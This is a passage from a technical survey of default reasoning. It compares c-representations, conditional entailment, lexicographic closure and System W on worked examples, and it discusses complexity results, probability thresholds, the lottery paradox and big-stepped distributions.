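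For the bird rules, the three rules that do not mention penguins need a penalty of at least 1, and each penguin rule needs a higher penalty than "birds fly". Any numbers that meet these conditions are allowed, such as 5, 1, 3, 6 and 20. The maximum entropy penalties, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, are the lowest.

Since there are many c-representations, we have to decide which of them count. *Sceptical* inference accepts a conclusion if it holds in every c-representation of the rules, and *credulous* inference accepts it if it holds in at least one. Sceptical inference accepts that penguins have wings, because a wingless penguin either breaks the rule about wings or is not a bird, and both raise the rank in every c-representation. It doesn't settle whether a penguin in class C flies. If "birds fly" has a penalty of 1, a flightless penguin in C has rank 1 plus the penalty of "Cs fly", and a flying one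 has the penalty of the penguin rule as its rank. Either rank can be higher, so credulous inference accepts both that the penguin flies and that it does not.

A third possibility is to use only the *minimal* c-representations, those in which we cannot lower any penalty without raising another or breaking a rule. The bird rules have only one, the maximum entropy ranking. The three rules about Swedes have two. Both give "Swedes are blond" a penalty of 1. One gives "Swedes are well-mannered" a penalty of 1 and "blond Swedes are well-mannered" a penalty of 0, and the other swaps these two penalties. Bourne and Parsons were left with the same two rankings after they excluded negative penalties.

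Stalnaker's composers show how much the choice matters. If we write one rule for each belief, that Verdi is Italian, that Bizet is French and that Satie is French, the only minimal c-representation gives each rule a penalty of 1. The three beliefs are then equally firm, and if we learn that all three composers are compatriots, we still believe that Satie is French.

Sceptical inference gives the answers that Stalnaker wanted. If we know only that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, Satie is French in every c-representation, since making him Italian always adds a penalty. We can no longer deny that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, because in some c-representations giving up the belief about Verdi incurs the lowest penalty. If we then learn that they are compatriots, "all French" incurs the Verdi penalty and "all Italian" incurs the other two together. Either total can be lower, so we suspend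 judgement about Satie. Sceptical inference therefore violates rational monotony, although each c-representation satisfies it. This is a reason to prefer sceptical inference if one thinks that rational people may leave some beliefs uncompared. Sceptical inference also still solves the drowning problem for penguins.

Sezgin, Kern-Isberner and Rott (2020), in *Inductive Reasoning with Difference-making Conditionals*, use c-representations for a more demanding kind of rule. "If it is cold, the pipe will break" normally suggests that the cold makes a difference. But a ranking can satisfy the ordinary rule simply because we expect the pipe to break in any weather. Sezgin and colleagues also require that we do *not* expect it to break if it is not cold:

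κ(not cold and not broken) ≤ κ(not cold and broken).

This second condition denies a rule, whereas users of System Z can only assert rules. It also invalidates right weakening, one of the principles of System P. For example, the cold makes a difference to whether the pipe breaks, but not to whether "the pipe breaks or the sun rises" is true, because we expect the sun to rise anyway.

### Many individuals and declared costs

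All the rules so far describe a single unnamed individual. *A Ranking Semantics for First-Order Conditionals* (Kern-Isberner and Thimm, 2012) extended c-representations to rules about many individuals, representing a class by its typical members. Hahn, Kern-Isberner and Meyer (2024) applied this approach to *description logics*, the languages in which formal ontologies define classes and the relations between them.

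A world now describes every named individual, and a rule's penalty counts once for each individual that breaks the rule:

κ(w) = κ₀ + the sum, over all rules, of the penalty × the number of individuals in w that break the rule.

The constant κ₀ shifts the ranks so that the lowest is 0, which is necessary when known facts make some exceptions unavoidable. A world with two flightless birds gets twice the penalty of a world with one. If we learn that Tweety cannot fly, every remaining world gets the same penalty for Tweety, so we still expect Polly to fly.

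Leisegang, Casini and Meyer (2025), in *Semantic Bridges Between First Order c-Representations and Cost-Based Semantics*, compare this formula with *cost-based semantics*, which Bienvenu and colleagues proposed in database research for answering questions from contradictory data. Each statement has a weight, the cost of a world is the total weight of its violations, and an answer is certain if it is true in every world with the lowest cost. Leisegang and colleagues show that the penalties of any c-representation can serve as weights. If facts and strict rules have infinite weight, the costs differ from the ranks only by the constant κ₀, so both methods order the worlds the same way.

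Conversely, a weighted database does not always yield a c-representation. Suppose a database gives "penguins are birds" a weight of 3, "birds fly" a weight of 2 and "penguins do not fly" a weight of 1. A flying penguin then gets a penalty of 1 and a flightless one gets at least 2. We can still use these penalties to answer questions, but they make flying penguins the normal kind, contrary to the third rule. Leisegang and colleagues prove that weights yield a c-representation exactly when, for every rule, the lowest penalty among worlds that verify it is less than the lowest penalty among worlds that falsify it. Their results cover only a finite list of named individuals.

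The two methods also treat facts differently. In a database, "Tweety is a penguin" can have a finite weight, because somebody may have entered it by mistake, while a c-representation treats facts as certain. To represent a doubtful fact in a c-representation, Leisegang and colleagues turn it into a rule about a class whose only member is Tweety. They also suggest that the methods for finding a c-representation's penalties might be used to compute the weights in a database, which its designer otherwise has to supply.

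## Lexicographic closure and System W: comparing which rules are broken

Summed penalties solve the drowning problem for penguins, but the penalties must be set somehow, and the answers can depend on their values. Three other systems do without penalties. They compare worlds directly by which rules each one breaks, with some rules taking precedence over others. In all three, "if A, normally B" follows when B is true in every A-world that no other A-world *beats*. The systems differ in when one world beats another.

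### Conditional entailment: only the priorities that the rules force

Hector Geffner developed *conditional entailment* with Pearl. It replaces System Z's labels with a priority order among the rules, which may leave many pairs uncompared. A set of rules *conflicts* with "if A, normally B" when A and the rules in the set, with those rules read as material implications, together imply that B is false. A priority order is *admissible* if every set that conflicts with a rule contains a rule of lower priority than that rule.

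World v is preferred to world w if they break different sets of rules and, for every rule that only v breaks, there is a higher-priority rule that only w breaks. A conclusion is accepted only if it follows under every admissible order.

Two conflicts among the bird rules constrain their priorities. "Penguins are birds" and "birds fly" together conflict with "penguins do not fly", so at least one of them must have lower priority than that rule. "Birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" together imply that a penguin is not a bird, which conflicts with "penguins are birds", so at least one of them must have lower priority than that rule. The two penguin rules cannot each have lower priority than the other, so "birds fly" must have lower priority than both. Nothing fixes the priority of the rules about wings and being airborne.

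A penguin that is a winged, flightless bird breaks only the rule "birds fly". If it had no wings, it would also break "birds have wings". Any other wingless penguin breaks at least one of the penguin rules, which have priority over "birds fly". The winged penguin is therefore preferred to every wingless one, so we can infer that penguins have wings.

We now add the rule "Cs fly" for the unrelated class C. A penguin in C breaks "penguins do not fly" if it flies, and breaks both "birds fly" and "Cs fly" if it doesn't. The flightless penguin would be preferred if both rules it breaks had lower priority than the penguin rule. "Birds fly" has lower priority, but no conflict forces "Cs fly" below the penguin rule, so whether the penguin flies stays open. This seems the right answer, since the rules contain nothing about how Cs compare with penguins. The answer also stays the same if we delete "birds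 fly".

### Lexicographic closure: counting from the most specific rules down

*Lexicographic closure* goes back to two independent proposals, by Salem Benferhat and colleagues in 1993 and by Daniel Lehmann in 1995, according to *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*. Benferhat and colleagues left the order of the rules to the user. Lehmann, in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, takes it from System Z:

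1. Give each rule its System Z label.
2. For each world, count the broken rules at each label.
3. To compare two worlds, find the highest label at which their counts differ. The world with fewer broken rules at that label beats the other.

A dictionary orders words in the same way, by the earliest letter at which they differ. Here are the counts for penguins, from the most normal kind to the least, where every flying penguin is also airborne:

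| The penguin is | Broken rules with label 1 | Broken rules with label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a flightless bird with wings | 0 | 1 |
| a flightless bird without wings | 0 | 2 |
| a flying bird with wings | 1 | 0 |
| flightless and not a bird | 1 | 0 |
| a flying bird without wings | 1 | 1 |
| flying and not a bird | 2 | 0 |

Penguins therefore have wings. Wingless birds also fly, because a wingless bird breaks one rule with label 0 if it flies and two if it does not.

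If one world has a lower rank than another in System Z, it is also preferred in lexicographic closure, because it breaks no rule at the highest label where the other breaks one. Every conclusion of System Z is therefore also a conclusion of lexicographic closure, though Lehmann makes an exception for if-parts that the rules treat as impossible. The shared conclusions include the doubtful one about class C. A flying penguin in C breaks one rule with label 1, and a flightless one breaks two with label 0, so the conclusion is that a penguin in C does not fly. As in System Z, this conclusion depends on "birds fly". *Probabilistic Default Reasoning with Conditional Constraints* describes this kind of failure by saying that lexicographic entailment does not preserve ambiguities.

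Lexicographic closure differs from maximum entropy in that breaking one rule with a higher label is always worse than breaking any number of rules with lower labels. In an example of Lehmann's, all we know about a penguin is that it flies or has no wings. It may be a flying bird, a bird with neither flight nor wings, or not a bird at all. Under maximum entropy, the best world of each kind has a total penalty of 2, so we can't conclude that the penguin is a bird. Under lexicographic closure, we conclude that it is a wingless, flightless bird, because only that world satisfies both penguin rules. Lehmann uses the example to show the difference and doesn't claim that it favours either system. The conclusion about class C follows from the same absolute precedence of higher labels.

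Lehmann had earlier defended System Z for leaving open whether a short Swede is blond, and explains the change of answer by distinguishing two readings of a rule. "Birds fly" can mean that typical birds fly. Read this way, the rule that birds have wings implies nothing about an untypical bird such as a penguin. "Birds fly" can also mean that we should presume a bird flies unless there is evidence to the contrary. Each rule is then a separate presumption, so evidence that a penguin doesn't fly leaves intact the presumption that it has wings. Lehmann considers rational closure correct for the first reading and lexicographic closure correct for the second. On this view, people who disagree about whether penguins inherit wings may mean different things by the rules.

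### System W: comparing sets of broken rules

System W, from Komo and Beierle's *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (2020), keeps the labels but compares which rules two worlds break instead of how many. The comparison uses the highest label at which the two worlds break different rules. World v beats world w if, at that label, w breaks every rule that v breaks and at least one more. If each world breaks a rule at that label that the other keeps, neither beats the other. Giordano and Gliozzi had defined the same comparison under another name in *A reconstruction of multipreference closure* (2019).

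A flightless penguin that is a bird breaks only "birds fly" if it has wings, and also breaks "birds have wings" if it has none. All other penguins break a rule with label 1. It follows that penguins have wings. In the class C case, the flightless penguin breaks no rule with label 1 and the flying one breaks "penguins do not fly", so System W also implies that the penguin does not fly.

| | Do penguins have wings? | Does a penguin in class C fly? |
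|---|---|---|
| System Z | undecided | no |
| Maximum entropy | yes | undecided |
| Conditional entailment | yes | undecided |
| Lexicographic closure | yes | no |
| System W | yes | no |

Komo and Beierle prove that System W yields every conclusion of System Z, so the answer about class C was unavoidable. They also prove that it yields everything that holds in all c-representations. Suppose "if A, normally B" does not follow in System W. Then B is false in some A-world w that no A-world with B beats. We can choose penalties so that each rule outweighs all rules with lower labels together and, within each label, each rule that w keeps outweighs all those that w breaks together. These penalties give a c-representation. Every A-world with B either breaks the same rules as w or, at the highest label where they differ, breaks a rule that w keeps. None of these worlds therefore has a lower rank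 than w, so the conclusion also fails in this c-representation.

System W satisfies System P, but no ranking function can reproduce it. A flightless penguin that is not a bird breaks "penguins are birds", while a flying penguin that is a bird breaks "penguins do not fly". Both rules have label 1, so neither world is more plausible than the other, whether or not the flying penguin has wings. A ranking function would therefore have to give all three worlds the same rank, but in System W the flying penguin with wings is more plausible than the one without.

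### One broken rule or two others

Counting and inclusion usually agree, because a world that breaks only some of the rules another world breaks also breaks a smaller number. They differ in cases like the following. Normally the bus runs, normally the bakery is open and normally the post office is open. Anna sets out by bus to buy bread and stamps, and comes home with neither. Either the bus did not run, or both shops were closed.

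All three rules have label 0. Under lexicographic closure we conclude that the bus did not run, because that explanation breaks only one rule and the other breaks two. Under System W we draw no conclusion about whether the bus ran, because neither explanation's set of broken rules contains the other's. We draw none under conditional entailment either, because the rules don't conflict and so none has to take priority over another.

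Lehmann considered both ways of comparing broken rules and chose counting because it satisfies rational monotony. In System W, we conclude from Anna's empty bag that the shops were either both open or both closed, but not that the bakery was open. Suppose a neighbour then tells us that the bakery was closed. Rational monotony requires us to keep the earlier conclusion and infer that the post office was closed too. System W does not support this inference because it prefers neither of the two remaining cases. If the post office was closed, the rules about the two shops are broken, and if it was open, the rules about the bakery and the bus are broken. Counting avoids the violation because it already led us to expect that the bakery was open. The neighbour's news contradicts that expectation, so rational monotony does not apply.

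Stalnaker's example of the three composers has the same structure, with Verdi in the place of the bus. Lexicographic closure implies that all three are French. System W leaves this open, as does sceptical inference from c-representations, and Stalnaker would also suspend judgement.

Counting also assumes that the exceptions are about equally rare and independent of each other. If each of the three rules fails independently on one day in a hundred, both shops are closed on only one day in 10,000, and a problem with the bus is the much more likely explanation. But if a local holiday closes both shops on one day in a hundred and the bus still runs, the two explanations are equally likely. The three rules don't distinguish between these situations, and System W accordingly draws no conclusion about which explanation is right.

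Giordano and Gliozzi object that the number of rules can depend merely on how they are worded. In one of their examples, students normally do not pay taxes, students are normally young, and employees are normally taxpayers who are not young. Lexicographic closure implies that a student with a job is young and pays no taxes, but only because there are two rules about students and one about employees. If we split the employee rule in two, neither conclusion follows. System W leaves the student's age and taxes open under either wording.

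System W still depends on wording in other ways. With the single employee rule, it concludes that a student with a job is either both young and untaxed or neither, because being only one of the two would break a student rule as well as the employee rule. After the split, each of the four combinations of age and tax status breaks two rules, and no pair of broken rules includes another, so this conclusion no longer follows. Lehmann admits that lexicographic closure is "extremely sensitive" to wording, says this is probably a drawback, and argues that any system based on presumptions will share it.

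Counting broken rules lets reasons add up, which can help or harm. Giordano and Gliozzi give the rules that Olympic swimmers are normally young, that adults are normally not young, and that employees are normally not young. For an adult Olympic swimmer with a job, lexicographic closure concludes that the swimmer is not young, because this breaks one rule instead of two. System W draws no conclusion. The lexicographic answer seems wrong for swimmers, and it would stay the same if we added that employees are normally adults, even though the two reasons would then overlap.

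Rational monotony does not require counting. Giordano and Gliozzi also rank each world by the length of the longest chain of worlds below it, where each world in the chain is preferred to the next one up. This ranking satisfies rational monotony and keeps all of System W's conclusions. In Anna's case, it also implies that the bus failed, because a world where only the bus fails has rank 1, while a world with both shops closed has rank 2. The world with both shops closed lies above a world with one shop closed, which lies above a world with no exceptions.

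The two rankings disagree about repeated rules. Suppose a set of rules includes the rule that students are young and cheerful three times in different words, along with one rule that night watchmen are not young and another that they are not cheerful. For a student who works as a night watchman, lexicographic closure treats breaking the three copies as worse than breaking the two rules about night watchmen, so the student is young and cheerful. In the chain ranking, no world can break one copy and keep another, so breaking all three adds only one step. Breaking both rules about night watchmen adds two steps, so the student is neither young nor cheerful. Ignoring copies seems better than giving a rule more weight because it is repeated.

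### Unrelated topics

Rules about penguins should not affect what we conclude about visibility at night. Haldimann and Beierle (2022), in *Inference with System W Satisfies Syntax Splitting*, test this requirement, which Rohit Parikh introduced for belief revision in 1999 and Kern-Isberner, Beierle and Gerhard Brewka adapted to rules in 2020. Suppose a set of rules divides into two groups that have no basic propositions in common. *Syntax splitting* combines two demands:

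- *Relevance*: conclusions about one topic depend only on the rules about that topic.
- *Independence*: information about the other topic, as long as it is consistent, neither adds nor removes such conclusions.

System Z violates independence. Haldimann and Beierle take the rules that birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly, and add that dark objects are normally not visible at night. The new rule has label 0. If we know only that an object is dark, we conclude that it is not visible at night. If we then learn that the object is a penguin, we can no longer say whether it is visible. A penguin already has rank 1 because it breaks "birds fly", and breaking the rule about dark objects as well doesn't raise that rank. The drowning problem therefore affects properties unrelated to birds. P-entailment also violates independence. It doesn't let us conclude that dark penguins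 are not visible at night, because we could consistently add a rule that they are.

System W meets both demands. The proof starts from the fact that a rule has the same label in the combined set as in its own group. This holds because we can combine any world for one topic with a world for the other that breaks no rules. Suppose A normally gives B, where both are about the first topic, and let D be information about the second. We need to show that A and D together normally give B.

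1. Take any world w in which A and D are true and B is false.
2. Change the part of w about the second topic so that it breaks no rules there. A is still true and B still false, so some world v with A and B beats the changed world. The changed world breaks only rules about the first topic, so v must win on those rules.
3. Build a new world from the first-topic part of v and the second-topic part of the original w. In this world A, B and D are all true.
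4. The new world breaks the same second-topic rules as w and does better on the first topic, so it beats w.

Every exception is therefore less preferred than some world in which B is true. Haldimann and Beierle prove the other direction, and relevance, by similar recombination. The argument also works for lexicographic closure, because the rules about the second topic add the same numbers to both worlds' counts. Inference from all c-representations also meets both demands.

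Syntax splitting does not settle whether to count broken rules, because it concerns information about one topic at a time, and Anna's empty bag is evidence about the bus and the shops together.

### What an answer costs

Computer scientists compare such systems by how fast the work grows, in the worst case, with the length of the rules. A yes-or-no problem is in *NP* if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Satisfiability is in NP because a single world in which a formula is true proves that the formula can be true. A problem is in *co-NP* if every "no" has such a proof. The class *P^NP* contains problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, if it can use a solver for NP problems. The class *Π₂ᵖ* contains questions of the form "for every X, is there a Y such that ...?", and researchers generally believe it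 is harder than P^NP. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

| System | Class | How to answer one question |
|---|---|---|
| P-entailment | co-NP | test whether the opposite rule makes the set inconsistent |
| System Z | P^NP, with about log n calls for n rules | search for the lowest labels, then compare two ranks |
| Maximum entropy | P^NP | search for penalties, which can have n binary digits |
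| Lexicographic closure | P^NP-complete | search for the lowest count at each label in turn |
| Conditional entailment | Π₂ᵖ-complete | consider all admissible orders |
| System W | Π₂ᵖ-complete | for every exception, look for a world that beats it |

The class for maximum entropy assumes a set of rules that the 1990 procedure can handle.

System Z needs few calls because one NP call can determine whether a valid set of labels exists with a total of at most k, and binary search on k finds the lowest total. In lexicographic closure, the search at each label depends on the result for the label above, so the calls must be made in sequence.

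System W compares two worlds using only the labels and the broken rules. For this reason, Komo and Beierle describe it as "as tractable as system Z". That is true of comparing two given worlds, and System W also avoids the search through penalties that inference from all c-representations requires. But deciding whether A normally gives B is harder. Suppose every rule has the form "normally, x is false", with a different basic proposition x in each rule. Then A normally gives B in System W exactly when B is true in every A-world whose set of true propositions we cannot shrink without making A false. This is the propositional form of McCarthy's circumscription, and deciding what follows under it is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

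Counting broken rules takes less computation because all the best worlds have the same score. Once we know that score, one more call can look for an exception that achieves it. With inclusion, the unbeaten worlds may break exponentially many different sets of rules, and no single score identifies them. So System W's more cautious answer to Anna's problem takes more computation in the worst case.

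Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2000), in *Default Reasoning from Conditional Knowledge Bases*, examined which restrictions on the rules make these problems easier. With Horn rules, System Z becomes tractable, but maximum entropy, lexicographic closure and conditional entailment stay as hard as before. Maximum entropy and lexicographic closure become tractable with *feedback-free* Horn rules, where the conclusions of rules do not feed back into the strict knowledge and the rules form small clusters that do not interfere with each other. Many hierarchies of classes with exceptions have this form.

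They also found that computing a ranking in advance does not generally make the remaining questions tractable, because each new question can contain a hard satisfiability problem. Lehmann suggests using rational closure as a "quick and dirty approximation". If System Z already yields a conclusion, there is no need to count broken rules.

### Standpoints and obligations

Two 2026 papers use lexicographic closure in logics for other subjects. *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (Leisegang, Meyer and Varzinczak, 2026) applies it to what different groups typically believe. In its example, physicists typically accept Newton's laws, which normally treat the force of gravity as variable. Astronomy and engineering are typically more specific versions of the physicists' standpoint, but engineers who work on Earth usually treat gravity as constant.

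The existing logic for such statements accepted only what holds in every model, so it did not yield even the conclusion that astronomers typically accept Newton's laws. Rational closure yields that conclusion but has the drowning problem. If physicists also typically accept the conservation of energy, engineers would not inherit this belief under rational closure, because they are already exceptional with respect to gravity. They do inherit it under lexicographic closure. Leisegang and colleagues translate a large part of the logic into ordinary rules, so existing algorithms still work and answering a question remains P^NP-complete.

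Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, considers rules of etiquette that the philosopher John Horty used as a test. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. If we rank worlds from best to worst and treat obligations like rules about what is normal, it follows that you ought not to be served asparagus. The same reasoning shows that birds are normally not penguins. The conclusion about penguins is harmless because exceptions are rare, but the one about asparagus is a problem because there is nothing wrong with being served asparagus.

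Parent therefore uses lexicographic comparison to rank worlds by how normal they are, and a method of Delgrande's to rank them by how good they are. Under lexicographic comparison, eating asparagus with your fingers still breaks the general rule. In Delgrande's method, you don't violate a general obligation if a more specific one overrides it and you comply with the specific one, so eating asparagus with your fingers is just as good as eating something else with a fork.

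## Ordinary probabilities: thresholds, lotteries and big-stepped distributions

The systems described so far treat exceptions as negligible. Adams lets the probability of an exception shrink towards zero, and ranking functions keep only the order of magnitude of that probability. But people say "birds fly" while knowing that a fair number of birds don't. A natural alternative is to accept "if A, normally B" when P(B | A) reaches a fixed threshold, such as 0.9, but much of System P then fails.

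### What breaks at 90 per cent

Suppose that 90 of a company's 100 trains are clean and 90 are punctual. The ten dirty trains are all punctual, so 80 trains are both clean and punctual. At a threshold of 0.9, trains are normally clean and normally punctual but not normally both, so the And rule fails.

Cautious monotony also fails for these trains. Only 80 of the 90 clean trains are punctual, or 88.9 per cent. We expected the next train to be clean, but when we see that it is, we have to stop expecting it to be punctual.

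The Or rule fails for the eleven chess and bridge players used earlier to illustrate Gilio's bounds, of whom only nine are punctual. The Cut rule fails if 90 of the 100 trains are clean, 81 of those are punctual, and the dirty trains are all late.

| Principle | Premises | Conclusion | The same example at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 90/100 and 90/100 | 80/100 = 0.800 | 0.980 |
| Cautious monotony | 90/100 and 90/100 | 80/90 = 0.889 | 0.9899 |
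| Or | 9/10 and 9/10 | 9/11 = 0.818 | 0.980 |
| Cut | 90/100 and 81/90 | 81/100 = 0.810 | 0.980 |

Raising the threshold does not help, because each conclusion also falls below the new one. The losses are small, though, and stay within the error bounds for System P. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, therefore calls the And rule "lossy" and compares it to compressing a photograph. We can use it if we start with probabilities well above the threshold and don't apply it too often. Strengthening the antecedent is much worse, since a single step can take us from "birds fly", with probability 0.95, to "penguins fly", with probability zero.

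### What holds at every threshold

The System P principles of reflexivity, left logical equivalence and right weakening never lower the probability. In 1996 the philosopher James Hawthorne added weaker versions of the other principles to these three and called the result System O.

| Principle | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Very cautious monotony | From A → (B ∧ C) infer (A ∧ B) → C |
| Exclusive Or | From A → C and B → C infer (A ∨ B) → C, if A and B cannot both be true |
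| Weak And | From A → B and (A ∧ not C) → C infer A → (B ∧ C) |

Very cautious monotony requires that trains are normally clean and punctual *together*. If 90 of 100 trains are both, then at least 90 per cent of the clean ones are punctual, because there are at most 100 clean trains and they include those 90. Exclusive Or holds because, when A and B cannot both be true, the probability of C given "A or B" is a weighted average of its probabilities given A and given B. The strange second premise of weak And can be true only if "A and not C" has probability zero. C is then certain given A, so adding it to the conclusion does not lower the conclusion's probability.

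In *The Quantitative/Qualitative Watershed for Rules of Uncertain Inference* (2007), Hawthorne and Makinson conjectured that System O yields every principle with finitely many premises that is sound at all thresholds. Jeff Paris and Richard Simmonds refuted this in 2009. One of their counterexamples uses three mutually exclusive classes, such as the cats, dogs and rabbits in an animal shelter. Suppose at least 90 per cent of the cats and dogs taken together are healthy, and the same is true of the cats and rabbits and of the dogs and rabbits. Adding up the three pairs counts every animal twice, so at least 90 per cent of all three classes together are healthy. This inference is sound at any threshold, but it cannot be derived in System O. Paris and Simmonds needed an infinite family of such principles to obtain all the sound ones.

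Another sound principle has a disjunction as its conclusion. If cats and dogs together are normally healthy, then cats are normally healthy or dogs are, because the proportion of healthy animals in the combined group is an average of the proportions for cats and for dogs, and an average cannot exceed both. This principle also goes beyond System O.

The logic of thresholds thus lies between System O and System P. According to Makinson, every principle with finitely many premises that holds at all thresholds is derivable in System P, and adding the And rule to System O yields cautious monotony, cut and Or. So anyone who wants System P for ordinary probabilities has to defend the And rule.

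### The lottery

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, which he first presented in 1959, is the standard objection to And. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, the probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999. If high probability is ever enough for accepting a statement, we should accept this one and the corresponding statement for every other ticket. We should then accept, by And, that no ticket will win, although we know that one will. Kyburg concluded that And is not a valid principle for rational belief.

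Ranking functions obey And, so they have to handle the lottery another way. If each of ten tickets has rank 1 for winning, then "some ticket wins" also has rank 1, the lowest of the ten ranks. We therefore disbelieve that some ticket will win as firmly as we disbelieve that ticket 7 will. If the organisers guarantee a winner, at least one ticket must have rank 0 for winning. If we also treat all the tickets alike, they all get rank 0, and we have no opinion about whether ticket 7 will lose, even if there are a million tickets.

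Probabilities of exclusive outcomes combine by addition, while ranks combine by taking the minimum. In a lottery with ten tickets and ε = 0.1, each ticket wins with probability 0.1, or ε¹, which corresponds to rank 1. The ten probabilities add up to 1, or ε⁰, which corresponds to rank 0, but the minimum of the ten ranks is still 1.

The problem can arise even without a guaranteed winner. Suppose a building has several smoke alarms, each independently faulty with probability ε.

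| Number of alarms | Probability that at least one is faulty, ε = 0.1 | The same, ε = 0.01 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.030 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.522 | 0.068 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.096 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99997 | 0.634 | 1 |

Under the ranking, we believe that all the alarms work, however many there are. With ε = 0.1, this belief is more likely to be false than true once there are seven or more alarms.

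Goldszmidt and Pearl concede that many small probabilities "do not accumulate into a strong argument". They defend ranks on the grounds that everyday chains of reasoning are short, but the argument about the alarms is a single step that rests on many assumptions at once. Their defence works better if it refers to the number of assumptions rather than the length of the chain. Assumptions that each fail once in a hundred times are harmless when there are three of them, but not when there are a hundred.

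Adams's definition does not strictly conflict with the lottery. It ensures a nearly certain conclusion only if we can make the premises probable enough, and with ten tickets and a guaranteed winner, the premises' errors cannot all be below 0.1. Makinson objects that the approach nevertheless restores And "without reserve or qualification". This is a fair complaint about how people use the logic, because someone who has accepted a list of rules and stopped tracking their errors gets no warning when the conclusions become unreliable.

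The other solution is to withhold judgement about each ticket, as in the ranking with only 0s. Kyburg answered that a standard this strict would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. Makinson adds that withholding judgement can do harm. If a friend is spending far too much on lottery tickets, someone with no opinion about whether the tickets will lose has little reason to speak up.

Makinson raised a companion problem in 1965. An author believes every statement in a book but writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. A person whose beliefs come from a ranking function cannot believe both, because believing each statement means believing that the book contains no errors. Makinson thinks the author is rational, and that people may keep an inconsistent set of beliefs if the contradiction arises only from many beliefs together and would take a lot of work to repair. An author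 could keep rechecking every source, but at some point the effort is no longer worthwhile.

### Why so many readings lead to System P

Probability thresholds violate the And rule, but infinitesimal probabilities, ranking functions, degrees of possibility and orderings of worlds by normality all lead to System P. In *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning*, Friedman and Halpern explain why. A *plausibility measure* gives every proposition a value, and some values may be incomparable. The only requirement is that a proposition is at least as plausible as anything that implies it. "If A, normally B" holds when "A and B" is more plausible than "A and not B", or when A has the lowest plausibility of all. Probabilities and ranks are special cases. For probabilities, the rule means that B is more likely than not, given A.

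The decisive condition concerns any three propositions A, B and C that exclude each other:

If "A or B" is more plausible than C, and "A or C" is more plausible than B, then A is more plausible than "B or C".

Three equally likely worlds violate this condition. Any two together have probability 2/3, more than the third, but no single world is more probable than the other two together. This is a three-ticket lottery, in which each ticket will probably lose but one is certain to win.

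Ranking functions satisfy the condition. The lowest-ranked worlds in which A, B or C is true can't be C-worlds, because "A or B" has a lower rank than C, and they can't be B-worlds, because "A or C" has a lower rank than B. So they are all A-worlds, and A has a lower rank than "B or C".

Friedman and Halpern show that the condition is equivalent to the And rule. It also yields cautious monotony and all but one case of Or. The remaining case needs a further condition, that if two propositions both have the lowest plausibility, so does their disjunction. A class of plausibility measures satisfies System P exactly when every measure in it meets both conditions.

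They also show that nothing beyond System P follows whenever the class is varied enough to place any finite list of mutually exclusive propositions in strict order of plausibility, with the last one impossible. All the usual classes meet this condition. Pearl had called it "remarkable" that such different interpretations give the same conclusions, but Friedman and Halpern consider it "almost inevitable".

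This weakens one argument for System P, that it has independent support from Adams's logic and the theory of Kraus and colleagues because the two agree. Both approaches build in the condition that validates the And rule, which Kyburg rejects. The result also explains why System Z has to select a single ranking to conclude that red birds fly.

### Distributions with big steps

Some ordinary distributions do satisfy the condition. Salem Benferhat, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade studied them in the 1990s, as did Paul Snow. In a *big-stepped distribution*, no two worlds are equally probable, and each world is more probable than all less probable worlds together. Here is one for the four possibilities about Tweety the bird:

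| World | Probability | All less probable worlds together |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary flying bird | 8/15 | 7/15 |
| flightless penguin | 4/15 | 3/15 |
| other flightless bird | 2/15 | 1/15 |
| flying penguin | 1/15 | 0 |

Whatever we learn about Tweety, the most probable remaining world is more probable than all the others combined. So B is more likely than not, given A, exactly when B is true in the most probable A-world. A ranking function with one world at each rank accepts B given A under the same condition, so "more likely than not" obeys both System P and rational monotony here.

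For example, Tweety flies with probability 9/15 and is not a penguin with probability 10/15. Both are true with probability 8/15. Adding more normal properties cannot lower this probability below 8/15, because the ordinary flying bird has all of them.

Big-stepped distributions can also rank any list of mutually exclusive propositions in strict order. By Friedman and Halpern's theorem, a conclusion therefore follows from premises in System P exactly when every big-stepped distribution that makes each premise more likely than not also makes the conclusion more likely than not. Adams's logic can thus be interpreted without limits or infinitesimals.

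A higher threshold requires bigger steps. At 0.9, each world must be more than nine times as probable as all the less probable ones together. Four worlds with probabilities in the ratio 1,000:100:10:1 meet this requirement, since 1,000 is more than 9 × 111. Ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3 with ε = 0.1 give this ratio.

The ban on ties is essential. In an example from Friedman and Halpern, three worlds have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Let q be true in the first and third worlds, and r in the second and third. Then q and r each have probability 0.6, but their conjunction has probability only 0.2, and the probability of q given r is only 1/3. The And rule and cautious monotony therefore both fail, even though each of the first two worlds outweighs the only less probable one.

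Few distributions are big-stepped. The five bird rules involve 32 worlds, and in a big-stepped distribution over that many, the most probable world must be more than a billion times as probable as the least probable one. If all distributions are equally likely, the chance that one of k worlds has more than half the probability is k/2^(k−1). Multiplying these chances for k from 3 up to the number of worlds gives the chance that a random distribution is big-stepped, which is 3/4 for three worlds, 3/8 for four, and about one in 6,700 for eight.

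Whether a distribution has big steps also depends on how finely we describe the possibilities. Suppose we toss a fair coin, which has nothing to do with Tweety, and include the result in each world. The ordinary flying bird's 8/15 splits into 4/15 with heads and 4/15 with tails. The statement "Tweety is an ordinary flying bird and the coin landed heads" is now probably false (11/15), and so is the same statement with tails. If both are false, Tweety is not an ordinary flying bird, but the probability of that is only 7/15, so And fails.

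### Beliefs that survive new evidence

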